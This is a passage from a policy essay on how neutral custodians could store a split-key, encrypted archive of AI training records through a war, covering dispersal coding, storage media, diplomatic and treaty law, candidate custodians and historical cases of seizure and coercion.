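The big data losses of 2025 and 2026 mostly involved files that existed in only one place. In September 2025 a fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computer systems for much of the South Korean government. It destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. The only destroyed system without a backup was G-Drive, where 125,000 officials stored their working files, and all 858 terabytes were lost.

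According to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*, a ministry official said G-Drive had no backup because it was "large-capacity, low-performance storage". The drives for a second copy would have cost about $39,000 at Baker and colleagues' price of $90 for a 2 TB drive, though running a backup service costs more than the drives. The ministry believed final reports had survived, because officials also filed them in a separate document system.

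Six days after the fire, only 110 of the 647 systems were working. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). That was a serious failing for public services, but a sealed archive does not need standby servers. Nobody will read it for years, so the custodians can take months to restore it, as long as another copy exists.

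Backups made the same difference in the war between Russia and Ukraine. After drone strikes, Yandex restored 97.16% of its customers' data and said it could not restore the rest, blaming damaged equipment and customers' lack of backups on its platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) describes these figures as shares of the data the strikes affected, so the loss may be a smaller part of everything Yandex stored. In Kyiv, a ballistic missile destroyed a data centre of the telecoms company Datagroup on 19 October, but the company kept serving customers from backup sites.

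Dispersal coding can protect the archive with much less storage than the 700 TB needed to give all seven custodians a full copy. Michael Rabin, a computer scientist at Harvard and the Hebrew University, published the method in 1989. It uses the same curves as Shamir's secret sharing, but for a different purpose.

Suppose a file consists of the numbers 10 and 20, and any two sites should be able to restore it. The computer draws the line 10 + 20x and gives each site one point on it:

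| Site | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored number | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |

Sites 1 and 3 can work out that the line rises by 40 over two steps, or 20 per step, so it must start at 10. This gives them both numbers in the file. Any other two sites can do the same. Each site stores one number for every two in the file, so its fragment is half the size of the original.

For the archive, the computer cuts the ciphertext into groups of four numbers and uses each group as the coefficients of a cubic curve. Each of the seven sites stores one point from every curve, and any four sites can restore the whole ciphertext. Each site's fragment is a quarter the size of the archive, or 25 TB, so the seven fragments take up 175 TB.

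In Shamir's method, three of the four coefficients are random, which hides the secret but makes each share as long as the secret. Rabin's method uses all four for data, so it saves space but hides very little. In the small example, anyone who reads site 1's piece learns that the file's two numbers add up to 30.

Hugo Krawczyk combined the two methods in 1993. The depositor encrypts the file, disperses the ciphertext with Rabin's method, and divides the short key with Shamir's. Each custodian then holds a 25 TB fragment of the ciphertext and a 32-byte share of the key. Rabin's method doesn't need to provide secrecy because the file is already encrypted.

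A site could return a damaged or forged fragment, which would spoil the result when combined with good ones. Publishing a hash of each fragment at sealing prevents this, and the seven hashes take up only 224 bytes in total. The depositor might also hand out fragments that don't fit together. But dispersal uses no random numbers, so anyone who has the full ciphertext can recompute the fragments and compare the hashes. A custodian or the verifier should do this before the depositor's own copy disappears.

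The table compares ways to store the ciphertext, again assuming each site has an independent 20% chance of destruction. The prices cover only the drives.

| Storage | Total size | Drives | Site losses it survives | Chance of losing the ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two full copies | 200 TB | $9,000 | 1 | 4% |
| Seven fragments, any four enough | 175 TB | $7,875 | 3 | 3.3% |
| Four full copies | 400 TB | $18,000 | 3 | 0.16% |
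| Seven full copies | 700 TB | $31,500 | 6 | 0.001% |

Seven fragments protect the records from accidents only slightly better than two full copies do. They protect much better against deliberate attack, because the enemy has to destroy four sites instead of two. Seven full copies are safer still, and two governments negotiating over AI could easily afford the extra $23,625.

Cost is therefore a weak argument for dispersal when there is only one archive, but moving the data is harder than storing it. Sending 100 TB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over nine days, while a 25 TB fragment takes between two and three. Dispersal would also save more storage if the archive kept a fuller record. Training a one-trillion-parameter model and saving 2,100 sets of weights, about the average that Lockwood counted, would produce 4,200 TB. Seven full copies would need 29,400 TB, while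 seven fragments would need 7,350 TB.

Dispersal also keeps any single custodian from holding the complete encrypted file. If the key leaked, a thief would still have to collect fragments from four sites to restore the file. This adds little protection if each custodian keeps its fragment and its key share in the same building, because a thief who robbed four buildings would have enough of both. Storing fragments and key shares with separate groups would make theft harder but increase the risk of permanent loss. If each group had seven members and a threshold of four, losing four sites from either group would make the records unrecoverable, and the risk would be 6.6% instead of 3.3%.

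Full copies of the ciphertext avoid this extra risk of loss, but they make a leaked key more dangerous, because a thief who has it could open the archive with the copy from any one site. If the parties worry more that the records will be destroyed than that they will be stolen, they should pay for full copies.

### Tapes, drives and test recoveries

The archive can be kept on tape, outside a data centre. Six cartridges of LTO-9, a common type of magnetic tape, hold 108 TB and fit in a shoebox, so a custodian could store them in a bank vault, a mine or an embassy basement. Keeping the tapes offline also protects them from hackers, who could delete several online copies in one night.

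The lifetimes below for each medium are rough. The longer ones come from manufacturers' ageing tests, because none of these products has existed for that long.

| Medium | Number needed for 100 TB | Usual lifetime in storage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drives, 2 TB | 50 | About 5 years | Moving parts can seize up |
| Solid-state drives, 4 TB | 25 | Months to a few years without power | Stored charge leaks away |
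| LTO-9 tapes, 18 TB | 6 | Up to 30 years | Needs a compatible tape drive |
| Archival Blu-ray discs, 100 GB | 1,000 | Several decades or more | Slow to write and read |

Tape drives tend to become obsolete before the tapes decay. The newest generation of drives, LTO-10, can't read LTO-9 tapes. A custodian would have to keep old drives working or copy the archive to new tapes every ten years or so. The ciphertext's published hash would reveal any copying error.

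A 32-byte share of the key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so a custodian could write the current share on each of two sheets of paper and keep them in separate safes. Share refresh requires custodians to destroy their old shares every few months, and the custodian could burn both sheets after the next refresh has succeeded. A steel plate engraved with the share would survive most fires, but it would be harder to destroy after a refresh.

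Regular tests are necessary because lost shares and faulty tapes usually go unnoticed until someone needs them. A custodian can test the ciphertext without holding the key or seeing the records, by reading the tapes, hashing their contents and comparing the result with the published value. At LTO-9's full speed of 400 megabytes a second, one drive can read 100 TB in just under three days.

Custodians can test their shares without opening the archive if they use threshold decryption. The verifier encrypts a test message with the archive's public key, and four custodians decrypt it together. Custodians 1 to 4 could do this in spring and custodians 4 to 7 in autumn, so every share would be tested at least once a year. The IACR could have detected the loss of Yung's key share with a test decryption during the month of voting, although with a three-of-three threshold it would still have had to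 restart the election.

A custodian whose share fails the test can recover it with the help of any four others, using Herzberg and colleagues' method. If the custodians test every year and replace missing shares, the archive is lost only when four shares disappear within the same year. A 20% chance of losing a share over ten years corresponds to about 2.2% a year, so the chance of losing the archive over the ten years is less than 0.01%, compared with 3.3% without repairs.

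That estimate assumes that losses come one at a time, spread evenly over the decade. In a war, losses are likely to come in clusters, as the strikes on Yandex did, and couriers might need weeks to carry the messages that restore a single share. Repairs made in peacetime would at least ensure that all seven shares existed when the fighting began.

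## Which neutral states and international bodies could serve as custodians?

A 20% chance of losing a share and a 10% chance of letting an enemy copy it may be about right for some custodians and far too low for others. Before signing, the parties would have to judge real governments and organisations, and five tests seem most important. A custodian should be independent of both sides, so that neither can give it orders or cut off its funding. This matters most for those who hold shares of the key. The law should stop police, courts and soldiers from taking what the custodian holds. Its buildings should be hard to reach or not worth attacking. Its staff should be able to refresh and test the shares. It should also have something to lose by cheating, such as a reputation that brings it business or influence.

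### The law of neutral territory

The *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (The Hague, 1907) is the main treaty on neutral countries in a land war. Its first article makes neutral territory inviolable, so a belligerent that attacked a custodian's vault there would break the law whatever the vault contained. The neutral country could fight back without becoming a party to the war.

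Storing a belligerent's encrypted records seems compatible with neutrality. Hague Convention V of 1907 forbids belligerents from setting up equipment on neutral soil to communicate with their forces, but an archive doesn't serve that purpose. A neutral government also doesn't have to stop belligerents from using its telegraph and telephone cables, and any restrictions it imposes must apply equally to both sides. Custodians could therefore keep exchanging the messages needed to refresh their key shares.

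The convention has no article on archives. But if a neutral government opened the record early for one side, lawyers would probably compare handing over an enemy's AI models to supplying weapons, which a neutral government may not itself do.

The convention has two large gaps. First, it applies only if every belligerent has joined it, and Britain, for example, signed but never ratified it. This gap is less serious because lawyers now treat the convention's main rules as custom that binds all states. The second gap, which matters more for custody, is that the convention protects a neutral country's territory from foreign armies but doesn't stop that country's own police from searching the vault or its courts from ordering the record's release.

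### Embassy and UN archives

International law protects embassy papers from local police, a protection that records don't get just from being in a neutral country. Article 24 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961) makes an embassy's archives and documents inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". The international lawyer Eileen Denza explains in *Inviolability of the Archives* that the drafters meant this to impose two duties on the host country. Its officials must leave the archives alone, and it must protect them from everyone else.

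These duties continue in wartime. If two countries break off relations, each must still protect the other's embassy and its archives. The departing diplomats may also leave the archives in the care of a third country that the host accepts. Denza writes in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, an introduction for the UN, that nearly every state has joined the treaty containing these rules and that states largely observe it.

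A depositor could use Article 24 on its own by sending the six tapes that hold the 100 TB archive in a diplomatic bag, which the host may not open, and storing them in its embassy in a neutral capital. The tapes would survive a missile strike on the depositor's data centres. But the ambassador could burn them on orders from home, so the verifier would gain little from the move.

Protection is less certain for another country's records, because the article covers the archives "of the mission". The Vienna Convention also forbids using an embassy in ways incompatible with its functions, and storing a foreign power's AI models is not an obvious function, although the two governments could make a special agreement about it. A custodian state would have a stronger claim to protection if it kept a second copy of its own key share in one of its embassies on another continent, because it could reasonably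 call the share its own official document. Its couriers could also carry refresh messages, since every country on their route must give a diplomatic bag in transit the same protection as the host does.

The UN has wider protection. Its convention on privileges and immunities (United Nations, 1946) makes all documents "belonging to it or held by it" inviolable. The words "held by it" would seem to cover a depositor's encrypted file, although a court might have to decide whether 100 TB of encrypted model weights count as a document. The UN's property is also immune from search and confiscation no matter who holds it, so the UN could put its own drives in a rented data centre without losing this protection. The convention allows the UN to waive its immunity from legal process, so the depositor would want a promise that it would never do so.

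### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

In June 2017, Estonia signed a treaty with Luxembourg so that it could keep copies of its most important government databases there. Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia didn't want to be the first country to go to court to find out whether the Vienna Convention's diplomatic rules applied to servers. The treaty, printed in the Luxembourg Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017), calls the Convention "not sufficient" for hosting data.

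Luxembourg provides Estonia with space in a state data centre, and no Luxembourg official, soldier or police officer may enter it without Estonia's approval. Their treaty presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency. Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process, and its data count as Estonian archives, which nobody may search or seize. Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own sites. If the two governments disagree about the treaty, three arbitrators decide, and the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint them if the parties don't.

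Most of this would suit an encrypted AI archive, but the treaty doesn't protect the data from its owner, as a sealed record would require. Estonia can delete its files at any time, and if the treaty ends, Luxembourg may hand them only to Estonia's representative. A version for AI records would have to bar the depositor from deleting or withdrawing the archive, and name the verifier as the recipient once the agreed condition was met.

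The notice period would need to change as well. Either country can end the treaty with 24 months' notice, so a host that grew nervous early in a long war could withdraw before the war ended. The parties could require a departing host to pass its copy to a successor first.

Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia has a clause worth copying unchanged. If Luxembourg cannot tell who represents Estonia, it must protect the data like its own archives and release them only to a legal representative of the state. The same problem could arise if a depositor lost a war and two rival governments each demanded its files.

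Estonia signed its data embassy treaty with an ally rather than a neutral state. Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept* describes Luxembourg as a "trusted ally" with highly certified state data centres. Monaco opened a similar site there in July 2021, according to *E-embassies in Luxembourg* on the government website luxembourg.public.lu, which describes the idea as hosting data in a friendly country. Nobody has yet shown that such an arrangement works when the host has to resist pressure from both the data's owner and the owner's enemy.

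### Treasures sent abroad in wartime

Art collections offer a closer parallel to a record deposited for the length of a war. The *Convention for the Protection of Cultural Property* (1954) treats damage to any people's cultural property as damage to the heritage of all mankind. Its First Protocol (1954) covers property that one country deposits in another to protect it from armed conflict. When hostilities end, the host must return the property to the authorities of the territory it came from.

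AI records would probably not qualify under the convention, which covers scientific collections and archives only if they are of great importance to cultural heritage. That would be hard to argue for the training logs of a secret model. The protocol would also return the record unopened to the depositor, who is the wrong recipient. The parties could keep the end of hostilities as the trigger for handing over the record and name a different recipient.

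They should also be careful with the phrase "authorities of the territory". In February 1939 the Spanish Republic sent paintings from the Prado museum to the League of Nations in Geneva. Franco won the civil war within weeks, and the League handed the paintings to his representatives. That was defensible for paintings, which belonged to Spain whoever governed it. Under the same rule, a country that defeated an AI depositor and installed a friendly government there could have that government collect the archive and destroy it.

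### AI proposals and their holders

Proposals for AI treaties cover how to produce trustworthy records in much more detail than who should keep them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that data centres could routinely produce verifiable records of their work, which investigators could later use to check claims about an incident. It describes what the records could prove, such as which safety tests a developer ran and when.

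*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, contains the most detailed plan for a neutral site. It proposes a data centre that a neutral state or an international institution controls and both sides inspect. In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves unless both sides agree. The data centre would be used to check sensitive models without showing them to the other side. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Harack and colleagues think a neutral country may be one of the best places for the data centre, but warn that any host could seize the building by force. They suggest several sites in different countries, so that no host can extract concessions by threatening to shut one down.

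Under this plan, each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building if it feared an attack. That protects the depositor's secrets, but in a wartime archive, a depositor that had cheated could use the same right to destroy the evidence and blame the war.

The other feature is the data centre's encryption, which in one version requires a key from each side to read the output. A variant adds keys that neutral parties hold. Because each key adds another layer of encryption, losing any one of them makes the data unreadable, as with a key split by XOR. Harack and colleagues note the same drawback in shared control over licences for AI chips, where every key holder has a veto if everyone must agree. They recommend that designers also consider rules that require only some of the holders to agree.

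The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create a new custodian, the International Superintelligence Agency, run by a director-general under a council of fifteen states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat but no veto. Under Article IV, countries must report medium-sized training runs in advance and give the agency checkpoints of the model whenever it asks. The agency keeps what it learns about these runs confidential unless it finds a violation. It then gives every party enough information to judge for itself.

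That rule would be sensible for peacetime inspection, but it would not keep the records securely sealed. The agency can read the checkpoints from the day it receives them, so a single theft or dishonest employee could expose them. In a war between two members, both of which could be sitting on the council, a finding against one would also give the other side information about its models directly.

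Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that even with encryption, trust in the holder still matters. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he imagines a secretariat, governed jointly by the United States and China, that receives tamper-evident records of chip use. He warns that the scheme can't reassure anyone if the parties don't trust the secretariat with their information. A government also has to consider what a rival could infer from the stored data using future AI systems, which is a good reason for the secretariat to hold as little readable data as possible.

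No published proposal seems to name a state or organisation that would keep AI records through a war. The parties would have to choose from candidates that nobody has assessed for this job.

### Switzerland

Switzerland probably passes more of the five tests than any other country. It has not fought a foreign war since 1815, it hosts the Red Cross and a major UN headquarters, and it has the necessary engineers and mountain vaults. Much of its influence also depends on other countries' trust in its discretion. Its reputation for discretion has suffered, most of all when journalists revealed in 2020 that the CIA and German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines.

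It's less certain that both sides would accept Switzerland as a custodian. After Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland adopted most of the EU's sanctions, as the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* acknowledges. Russia said Switzerland was no longer neutral and, in August 2022, refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow. China might draw the same conclusion if Switzerland joined Western sanctions during a war over Taiwan.

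On 27 September 2026, Swiss voters decided on an initiative for stricter neutrality, which would have banned non-UN sanctions on belligerents and most cooperation with military alliances. Opponents called it pro-Russian, and 70.1% of voters rejected it, according to New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026). Every canton voted against it. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said Switzerland would remain neutral and keep deciding on sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

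As a result, a depositor cannot predict how Switzerland would treat it in a war. But neutrality still influences Swiss decisions. The 1907 convention requires a neutral country that restricts arms exports to treat both sides equally, and Switzerland relied on that principle when it refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine, despite heavy criticism from its neighbours. It might also refuse a friendly government's request for a key share.

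### Singapore and other non-aligned states

Singapore has excellent data centres and engineers, and its economy depends on both American and Chinese companies trusting it. It belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of countries that formally side with no major power. But it has let American forces use its air and naval bases since 1990. Bahrain and the UAE also host American bases, and Iranian drones hit data centres in both countries. Singapore also lies beside shipping routes that a war between the United States and China would probably disrupt. The island is so small that any two storage sites on it would be close together, although an embassy abroad could hold a second copy of Singapore's share.

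Other candidates are closer to one side than the other. India is non-aligned by tradition but has a disputed border with China. Brazil and South Africa are far from any likely battlefield in the Pacific, but they belong to BRICS with China and Russia. Austria and Ireland are militarily neutral, but as EU members they take part in its sanctions. Each of these countries could store a 32-byte number safely, so the main difficulty is getting both sides to agree.

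### International organisations

Arms control experience suggests that two countries making a treaty alone would not ask an international organisation to help. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) uses an Uppsala University database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. For instance, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years. In treaties with more than two members, an organisation supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time.

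These figures are about inspectors, whose job differs from a custodian's. An American inspector in China would have to go home when a war began, just when a custodian's work becomes important. So two countries might inspect each other and still want outsiders to hold the key to their records.

The IAEA has the most relevant experience. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and it has handled seals, cameras and confidential declarations for decades. Its weakness is a lack of independence, since the United States, China and Russia all sit on its board, and a depositor at war might come to distrust it as Iran has. Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against giving the IAEA extra duties for AI, although keeping one share of a split key in a safe would take far less work than inspecting data centres.

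The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 staff enforcing the ban on chemical weapons, and it regularly handles chemical companies' trade secrets. It is based in The Hague, in a NATO country, and in 2002 its members dismissed its director-general under American pressure. It also limits most staff to seven years. If a record were sealed for ten years, most of the staff who were there when it arrived would have left before it was opened, so the OPCW would have to rely on written procedures to keep its share of the key safe.

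The UN has the best legal protection, but it is too close to the likely belligerents. The United States and China can each veto the choice of secretary-general, and the UN's main headquarters is in New York, so a share stored there would be on a likely belligerent's territory. The share would be safer at the UN's offices in Geneva, Vienna or Nairobi.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a private Swiss organisation that visits prisoners of war, already keeps confidential records for opposing sides. In both world wars it maintained card indexes on millions of prisoners. Each side in a war has an interest in the ICRC's survival because it looks after that side's captured soldiers. If it misused its share of a key, it could lose access to prisoners everywhere, so it has more to lose than any other candidate. It might refuse the job for the same reason, since a dispute over an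 AI archive could end its prison visits, and it could hardly justify that risk as humanitarian work. It is also vulnerable to hacking. In January 2022 it discovered that hackers had reached the personal data of more than 515,000 people on its servers.

The treaty founding a new AI agency could give it the job of custody and legally protect whatever it holds. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new agency for inspections, but expect it to have trouble hiring. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Hiring is less of a problem for custody, which needs careful archivists and a few cryptographers. More seriously, a new agency would have no reputation to lose, and its funders might stop paying if they went to war with each other. It might be a reasonable custodian for one share, but would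 be a bad one for several.

### The neutrals of 1939

Wars tend to change which countries are neutral. Excluding Iceland, Italy and the smallest states, twenty European countries were outside the Second World War when it began in September 1939.

| What happened | Countries |
|---|---|
| Germany, Italy or the Soviet Union invaded or occupied them | Finland (1939); Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway (1940); Yugoslavia (1941) |
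| They joined the Axis | Hungary, Romania (1940); Bulgaria (1941) |
| They stayed out until at least 1945 | Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey |

Eleven of the twenty were attacked or occupied despite the 1907 convention. Even those that stayed neutral were not entirely safe. In April 1944 American bombers mistakenly hit the Swiss town of Schaffhausen and killed about forty people. A good record then is little guide to today, because four of the six countries in the last row have since joined NATO. Sweden, the most recent, joined in 2024.

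Britain and the Soviet Union invaded neutral Iran in 1941. No army invaded the Latin American neutrals, but by 1945 all of them had declared war on at least one Axis power. A key share held in Buenos Aires would have been physically safe, but its custodian would no longer have been neutral.

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, was based in Geneva. In the summer of 1940, with German and Italian forces on most of Switzerland's borders, it sent its economists to Princeton in the United States and cut its remaining staff to about a hundred. The United States was safer, but it entered the war sixteen months later. Most of the League's records stayed in Geneva. The UN inherited them in 1946 and still keeps them there.

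The records survived because nobody invaded Switzerland. The League could have done little to protect them, and its leadership was unreliable. Its secretary-general, the Frenchman Joseph Avenol, offered his services to the Vichy government after France surrendered in 1940. He resigned that summer, and Seán Lester, from neutral Ireland, kept the organisation going. Any international body runs a similar risk, because its leader may come from a country that loses the war.

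### How many custodians have to stay neutral?

This history is less discouraging if the key is split, because no particular custodian has to stay neutral. In the running example, the arrangement still works if any three of the seven custodians are overrun or change sides.

But a split key would not have protected an archive whose custodians were chosen carelessly. There are 77,520 ways to pick seven of the twenty European neutrals of 1939. In only 6,020 of them, about 8%, did at least four of the seven stay out of the war until 1945. In the other 92%, Germany at some point occupied or had on its side at least four of the seven, which could have given it enough shares to open the archive.

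Quick action would have improved these odds. Suppose the custodians had been Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden and Switzerland. Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on 9 April 1940, and Belgium and the Netherlands on 10 May, so it could have captured four shares in 31 days if nobody had reacted. If the other five custodians had refreshed their shares in April, the Danish and Norwegian shares would have been useless to Germany. But after 10 May only three custodians would have remained free, too few to open the archive. To keep the archive both sealed and readable, the five would have had to hand the key to a new group within those 31 days, with replacements outside Germany's reach.

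Custodians could also destroy a share before soldiers arrived, since burning a sheet of paper takes seconds. Even in Denmark, which surrendered within hours, they would have had enough time. This protects the seal but leaves the group with one fewer share, so it can be done only three times before someone restores the missing ones.

The parties can avoid depending on such speed by choosing custodians so that no army or alliance can reach more than three of the seven. They can also ensure that no more than three sympathize politically with the same side. The seven then need not all be perfectly neutral, and a government that one side distrusts can still hold a share.

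## How could the records be forced, stolen or leaked before the war ends?

An enemy can get a custodian's share of the key without military force. A court can order the custodian to hand it over, a government can threaten the custodian's staff or secretly own its equipment supplier, police can raid its offices, and hackers can break into its computers. Each of these has happened to trusted organisations, although none of those organisations held part of a split key.

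### Court orders that cross borders

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment messages between banks worldwide. In 2001 it kept a full copy of its messages at each of two centres, in the Netherlands and the United States, so that either could take over if the other failed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began to subpoena large batches of messages from the American centre and search them for terrorists' payments. SWIFT complied, and the public learned of the programme only when newspapers reported it in June 2006.

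Belgium's privacy commission found that year that SWIFT had violated EU privacy rules. The prime minister said the company was caught between American and European law, and his government declined to stop the transfers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*. After a longer review, the commission concluded in December 2008 that SWIFT had been required to obey lawful American subpoenas, as Swift (2008) announced.

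SWIFT solved the problem by opening a centre in Switzerland and, from the beginning of 2010, keeping messages sent within Europe only at its Dutch and Swiss centres. American subpoenas no longer reached them, so the United States had to negotiate. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement, and a second took effect on 1 August 2010, according to SWIFT's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*. The Treasury still gets data under this agreement, but no longer by its own order alone, because Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request before any data leaves.

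SWIFT kept a copy of its data in America in case of breakdowns, which exposed all of it to American courts. A subpoena to one custodian of the sealed archive would produce only one key share or an unreadable copy of the ciphertext. To open the archive by legal means, a government would need enforceable orders against four of the seven custodians. Placing the seven in different countries gives less protection than it seems to, because countries often enforce each other's legal requests.

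The Belfast Project, an oral history archive at Boston College, recorded former paramilitaries talking about the Troubles, the thirty-year conflict in Northern Ireland, and promised to keep the interviews private until the speakers died, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ruling reopens old 'Troubles' in Northern Ireland*. The tapes were in the United States, out of reach of the British police. But in 2011 the US Justice Department, acting under a legal assistance treaty with Britain, subpoenaed every record connected with the IRA's 1972 murder of Jean McConville, a Belfast mother of ten.

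A federal appeals court rejected a challenge by two of the project's researchers, as Letters Blogatory's *The First Circuit’s Belfast Project Decision* (2012) explains. In 2013 the same court cut the number of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11 because the rest were not relevant, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The college's contract with the project's director promised confidentiality only as far as American law allowed, but the forms the interviewees signed did not mention that limit. The college later offered to return the recordings to interviewees who wanted them.

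The project labelled some tapes with codes and kept the names on a separate list. When the police asked for the tapes, the college could not find the part of the list that identified three of the seven speakers concerned, according to its student newspaper, The Heights. Keeping the names separate gave those three some protection, though a listener might still have recognised their voices.

The parties to an AI treaty should therefore consider the agreements between custodian countries as well as their number. Switzerland, for example, has had a legal assistance treaty with the United States since the 1970s. Each custodian's government could exempt its share from all legal assistance requests, both in the custody treaty and in its own law. A parliament could repeal that law during a war, but four parliaments would have to repeal theirs before the archive was at risk.

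### Threats against officials

During the 1930s, as the German threat grew, Czechoslovakia's central bank sent gold abroad. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel bank that serves central banks, held some of it in its account at the Bank of England in London. German troops occupied Prague in March 1939. Days later the BIS received an order from the Czechoslovak bank to transfer gold to the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank.

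The BIS obeyed the order, which later turned out to have been given under duress, as the BIS acknowledges in its own history. *The Bank for International Settlements actually financed Hitler's war machine* (2013), a hostile account, describes armed soldiers ordering the Czech directors, on pain of death, to send two requests. One covered 23.1 tonnes of gold in the BIS account, and the other almost 27 tonnes that the Czechoslovak bank held in its own name at the Bank of England. The second request failed because Britain had blocked Czechoslovak assets. The gold that moved was worth £5.6 million. About £4 million of it went to banks in the Netherlands and Belgium, and the rest went on sale in London, according to Bank of England records described by Quinn (2013).

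In May 1939, a member of parliament asked which law governed the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), and the chancellor, Sir John Simon, referred him to a 1930 convention and the bank's charter (Hansard (1939)). These made the bank's assets immune from seizure in peace and war, and the government's lawyers concluded that Britain could not stop the Bank of England from following BIS instructions. Similar immunity would help protect a custodian's vault, but it could also prevent an outside government from stopping a transfer made under threat, as it did in 1939.

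The Czech directors could not move the gold by themselves, since the banks in Basel and London had to act on their request. This did not protect them from threats, because the soldiers only wanted their signatures. A custodian with one share of the archive's key is in a similar position. It can truthfully say that it cannot open the archive alone, and an enemy with no other shares gains little by threatening it. But it can still hand over its share, and an enemy that already has three shares needs only a fourth to open the archive.

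A frightened official might hand over a false share. Anyone with the published check values could detect this using Feldman's check, which also lets custodians detect a bad share from the depositor. The parties could show these values only to the custodians and the verifier, but this wouldn't help if the verifier was making the threat.

The share would be safer if the threatened officials could not recover it by themselves. A custodian could divide its share again, so that any two of three offices could recover it, and put two of the offices in embassies on other continents. Soldiers in the capital would then find only one piece. This would make coercion harder but not impossible, because the soldiers might not believe that the other pieces were abroad, or might threaten the diplomats' families.

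The BIS was more careful after the Soviet Union occupied the Baltic states in 1940. It refused orders to transfer their gold to Moscow and returned the gold after they regained independence. Custodians could similarly agree in advance to ignore every message from a colleague whose capital is under occupation. The others can refresh their key shares without that colleague.

### Equipment with a secret owner

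The CIA and its German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. They could read its customers' messages without the customers handing anything over. More than 100 countries bought the machines, trusting in Swiss neutrality, according to Swissinfo. The BND sold its stake in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

The Swiss government did not protect the customers either. From autumn 1993, Swiss intelligence knew that foreign services owned the company and that it exported "weak" devices. It began collecting technical details and customer lists so it could break the encryption itself, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, 2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee. The service failed to tell the responsible minister, according to the English summary of *The report of a Swiss investigation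 into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). The committee concluded that the government shared responsibility for the exports, according to SecurityWeek.

If all seven custodians refreshed their shares on the same machine, whoever secretly owned it could copy every share, even though the custodians lived under different laws and could not read the archive. So no supplier should equip more than three of the seven custodians.

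A rigged machine can produce numbers that look random but that its owner can predict, so each custodian could make its own random numbers by rolling dice. A hundred rolls of an ordinary die give slightly more than 256 bits of randomness, so the three random coefficients for a refresh would take 300 rolls. If a custodian also doubted its dice, it could XOR the result with a number from the machine, and the machine's owner would then have to predict both.

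### Seized documents

On 3 December 2013, Australian agents searched the Canberra office of a lawyer for Timor-Leste and took documents and data. Australia said it did this to protect national security. The two countries were in arbitration over a treaty on oil and gas in the Timor Sea, and Timor-Leste accused Australia of bugging its cabinet's offices during the treaty negotiations.

Timor-Leste applied to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) two weeks later. On 3 March 2014 the court ordered Australia to keep the material under seal and not to use it against Timor-Leste while the case continued (ICJ's *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014)). According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, the court appears to have accepted that a state has a right to confidential dealings with its lawyers. In 2015 Australia asked to return the material, the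 court agreed, and Timor-Leste dropped the case, so the court never decided whether the seizure was legal.

The order was a fairly good outcome for a small country facing a much larger neighbour, but Australia had already had the papers for ninety days. Someone could photograph a 32-byte share in a few seconds, and no court order can undo that. Replacing the shares is a better remedy. If the other six custodians completed a refresh within those ninety days, the seized share would become useless, whatever the court decided.

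A dispute over the archive between two states at war might never reach the International Court of Justice. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so the custody treaty would have to give it power over such disputes.

### Hackers and shares kept online

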